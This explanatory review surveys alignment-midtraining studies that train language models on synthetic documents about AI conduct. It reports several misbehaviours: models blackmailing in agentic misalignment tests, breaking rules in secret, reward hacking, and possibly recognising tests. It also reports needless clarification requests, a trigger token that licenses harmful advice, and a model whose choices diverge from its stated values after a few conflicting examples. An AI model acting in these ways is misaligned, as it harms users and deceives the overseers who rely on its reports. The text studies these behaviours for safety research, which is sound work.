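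A model can learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than its wording. However, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

### What better conversations can achieve

Training on documents worked in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the most efficient method used conversations. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

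The team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

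Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy partly supports this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10% of those answers. When each training response began by stating the policy of always boxing the answer, it boxed 95%. But an irrelevant sentence, which said only that the question was one of a larger set, also raised the figure, from 10% to 63%. The researchers can't explain this increase, but it means that some of the apparent effect of giving a reason may have another cause.

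Anthropic also checked whether the gains persist through reinforcement learning. The team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on all four in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The models that started out better stayed better, and all of them continued to improve. This is a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

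Anthropic has used these techniques in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and none of those models misbehaved on the agentic misalignment tests. They were also trained on better safety data and in new reinforcement-learning environments, so their results don't isolate the effect of the documents.

### Little effect in an OpenAI reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes testing Tice's synthetic documents on a reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well, the second trained on the same number of documents in which they behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out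 safety training so that it couldn't hide the documents' effect.

The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice's multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the documents. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three models scored much higher. The gap also shrank on the questions drawn from a textbook, which resemble the documents slightly less.

On tests still further from the training documents, the models no longer ranked in the same order. Seven chat tests covered topics such as deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, while the other did better on a test of concern for human welfare. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained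 without the documents. The three models had similar average scores on tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

Surprisingly, documents about misbehaving AI can improve a model's conduct. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AI makes alignment more prominent for the model, so that it learns good habits faster in later training. If so, the values the documents portrayed hardly mattered. Tice's team had similarly found that its model trained on bad examples behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. The OpenAI researchers also mention that the models might only have become better at recognising tests.

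### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues built an artificial world to find out when the method fails. In it, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A set of rules called the Charter determines which crew should get each job. For example, a crew must have enough skill and have completed fewer than three voyages that week, and ties go first to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. The Charter never mentions price. The rival motive is profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

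The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on about 47,600 documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, four times each, and another on a similar number about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned both versions on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the Charter and profit always favoured the same crew. They then tested both on cases where the Charter and profit favoured different crews. They also repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones that followed the opposite motive to the one in that version's documents.

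| Documents | Choice measured | All 8,192 examples ambiguous | 164 examples conflict with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | crew required by the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| About profit | cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The left-hand results confirm that documents can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples. The right-hand results show that 164 conflicting examples, 2% of the data, were enough to reverse this. They had more influence than their share of the data suggests because they all favoured the same motive, while the other 8,028 examples, by Bayes' rule, gave no evidence about which motive was correct. A mixture with 10% of examples favouring each motive also removed most of the benefit of the documents.

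A developer might easily miss such a change. After the 164 examples, the Charter model could still explain the Charter and still claimed to prefer rules to profit, but its choices no longer matched that preference.

The team also added opposing examples to Li's agentic misalignment training. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. At 20%, the model with documents was back at the original Qwen2.5's rate. Qwen3 reached its original rate only at 80%. The documents gave some protection, more than in the trading world, probably because the remaining conversations supported the spec instead of being ambiguous.

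### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Researchers also hope that midtraining will cover situations that the conversations leave out. Seven of the Charter's clauses can decide which crew gets a job. Baines's team described all seven in the documents, but only five affected the choice of crew in the fine-tuning examples, which this time clearly followed the Charter. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

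Even this partial success depended on demonstrations. Many of the documents included examples of a dispatcher applying a clause. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use descriptions to teach good conduct in situations too rare or dangerous to demonstrate.

A second invented world gave a worse result. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples used four of the rules and omitted four others. GLM followed the omitted rules 75% of the time before fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In Gemma 4 12B, the rate dropped from 48% to 9%. The examples may have counted as evidence against the omitted rules, since a thousand programs without a feature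 could suggest that programmers don't use it.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the Charter documents. They raised rule-following in a version of Gemma 4 26B by 34 percentage points over a control with supervised examples, but by 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments and no written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

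These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and their rules are arbitrary. For example, the clause on weekly voyages wouldn't help a model guess that ties go to the crew with more deferrals. Honesty and concern for others are connected in many pretraining texts, so a model might extend them to new cases more easily. But real post-training data contains mistakes and badly designed rewards, and the team could control its data far better than a large developer can.

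### Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents in the trial that taught it desirable traits through conversations. Google DeepMind tested whether the model would validate a user's delusions while acting as a therapist, break constraints to meet a target, show agentic misalignment, or abandon its traits under pressure from another AI over five turns. Training on conversations improved the results on all four tests. Training on documents improved most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations.

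The team needed many weeks to get this far with documents, and early attempts often badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because it had not yet learned chat skills that the documents could overwrite. Losing skills can also distort a safety test, because a model that has forgotten how to use tools may appear to be refusing to misuse them.

The early models could list the right values when asked but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. The team suspects that its first documents forced traits into situations where they didn't belong, and that explaining when a trait should give way to something else helped. The same problem occurred with example conversations. A set in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification taught the model to ask for it all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

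### Documents that explain away bad data

Midtraining could also prepare a model for training data that is known to be partly bad. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and wrote documents saying that AI systems may misbehave for research purposes when the token is present but behave normally otherwise. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the token in the prompt.

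When tested without the token, the best-prepared model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The best-prepared model still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German.

An easier method was to tell an ordinary model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice. This suppressed the risky advice more and preserved the harmless features better than midtraining did. The midtraining results also didn't hold up reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the training prompts could bring the bad behaviour back without the token. The experiment confirms that documents can shape what a model later learns, and that the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

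### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Models | Effect away from the training situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens on a spec about self-preservation | conversations that follow the spec | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | up to 350 million tokens on Claude's constitution, with stories | general or constitution-based conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Claude Sonnet and Haiku | large |
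| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of scenarios about AI in general | reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, no safety training | about the size of o4-mini | little, except on blackmail |
| Google DeepMind | descriptions of Gemini's traits | conversations that show the traits, mixed with ordinary ones | Gemini 3 Flash | positive on most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | up to a billion tokens, counting repeats, on invented rules | ambiguous, supporting or conflicting examples | 4 to 110 billion parameters | from strong to none |

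The amount of text doesn't explain the conflict. OpenAI used about as much as Anthropic's largest collection and eight times as much as Li's team. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, although the documents never affected the smallest model in the stress tests, which had 4 billion parameters.

The conversations that models are trained on after the documents are a more likely explanation. Li's team found that training on both documents and conversations had a much larger effect than training on either alone, and OpenAI's models weren't trained on conversations that demonstrated good values. Minder and colleagues similarly found that the benefit from pretraining largely disappeared unless post-training matched it. Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19% is harder to explain this way, because the conversations in that comparison were all general. But they came from Anthropic's production training,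 and may have sounded enough like Claude to make the models act like the character described in the documents.

The choice of test explains more of the disagreement than the headline results suggest. Li and Anthropic got their best results on blackmail and similar reactions to being replaced, and blackmail is also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly helped. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagree less about blackmail than about whether improvement on it predicts other behaviour. OpenAI's models also scored well on Tice's questions without any documents, so they had less room to improve there.

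The studies differ in their reinforcement learning, and this difference is the hardest to assess. Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness, OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, and the rewards in the trading world didn't distinguish between the motives. The documents kept their effect in Anthropic's study and lost most of it in the other two. None of the studies compares models with and without the documents after the sequence a developer would use, which is training on matching conversations followed by a long run of reinforcement learning on capabilities.

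Reinforcement learning can also instil values without a document stage beforehand. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added a small share of conversations testing honesty, openness to correction and similar traits to an otherwise standard run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computing. Training on health conversations alone still reduced deception and reward hacking in other areas. The team didn't test whether training on documents as well would have added to these gains.
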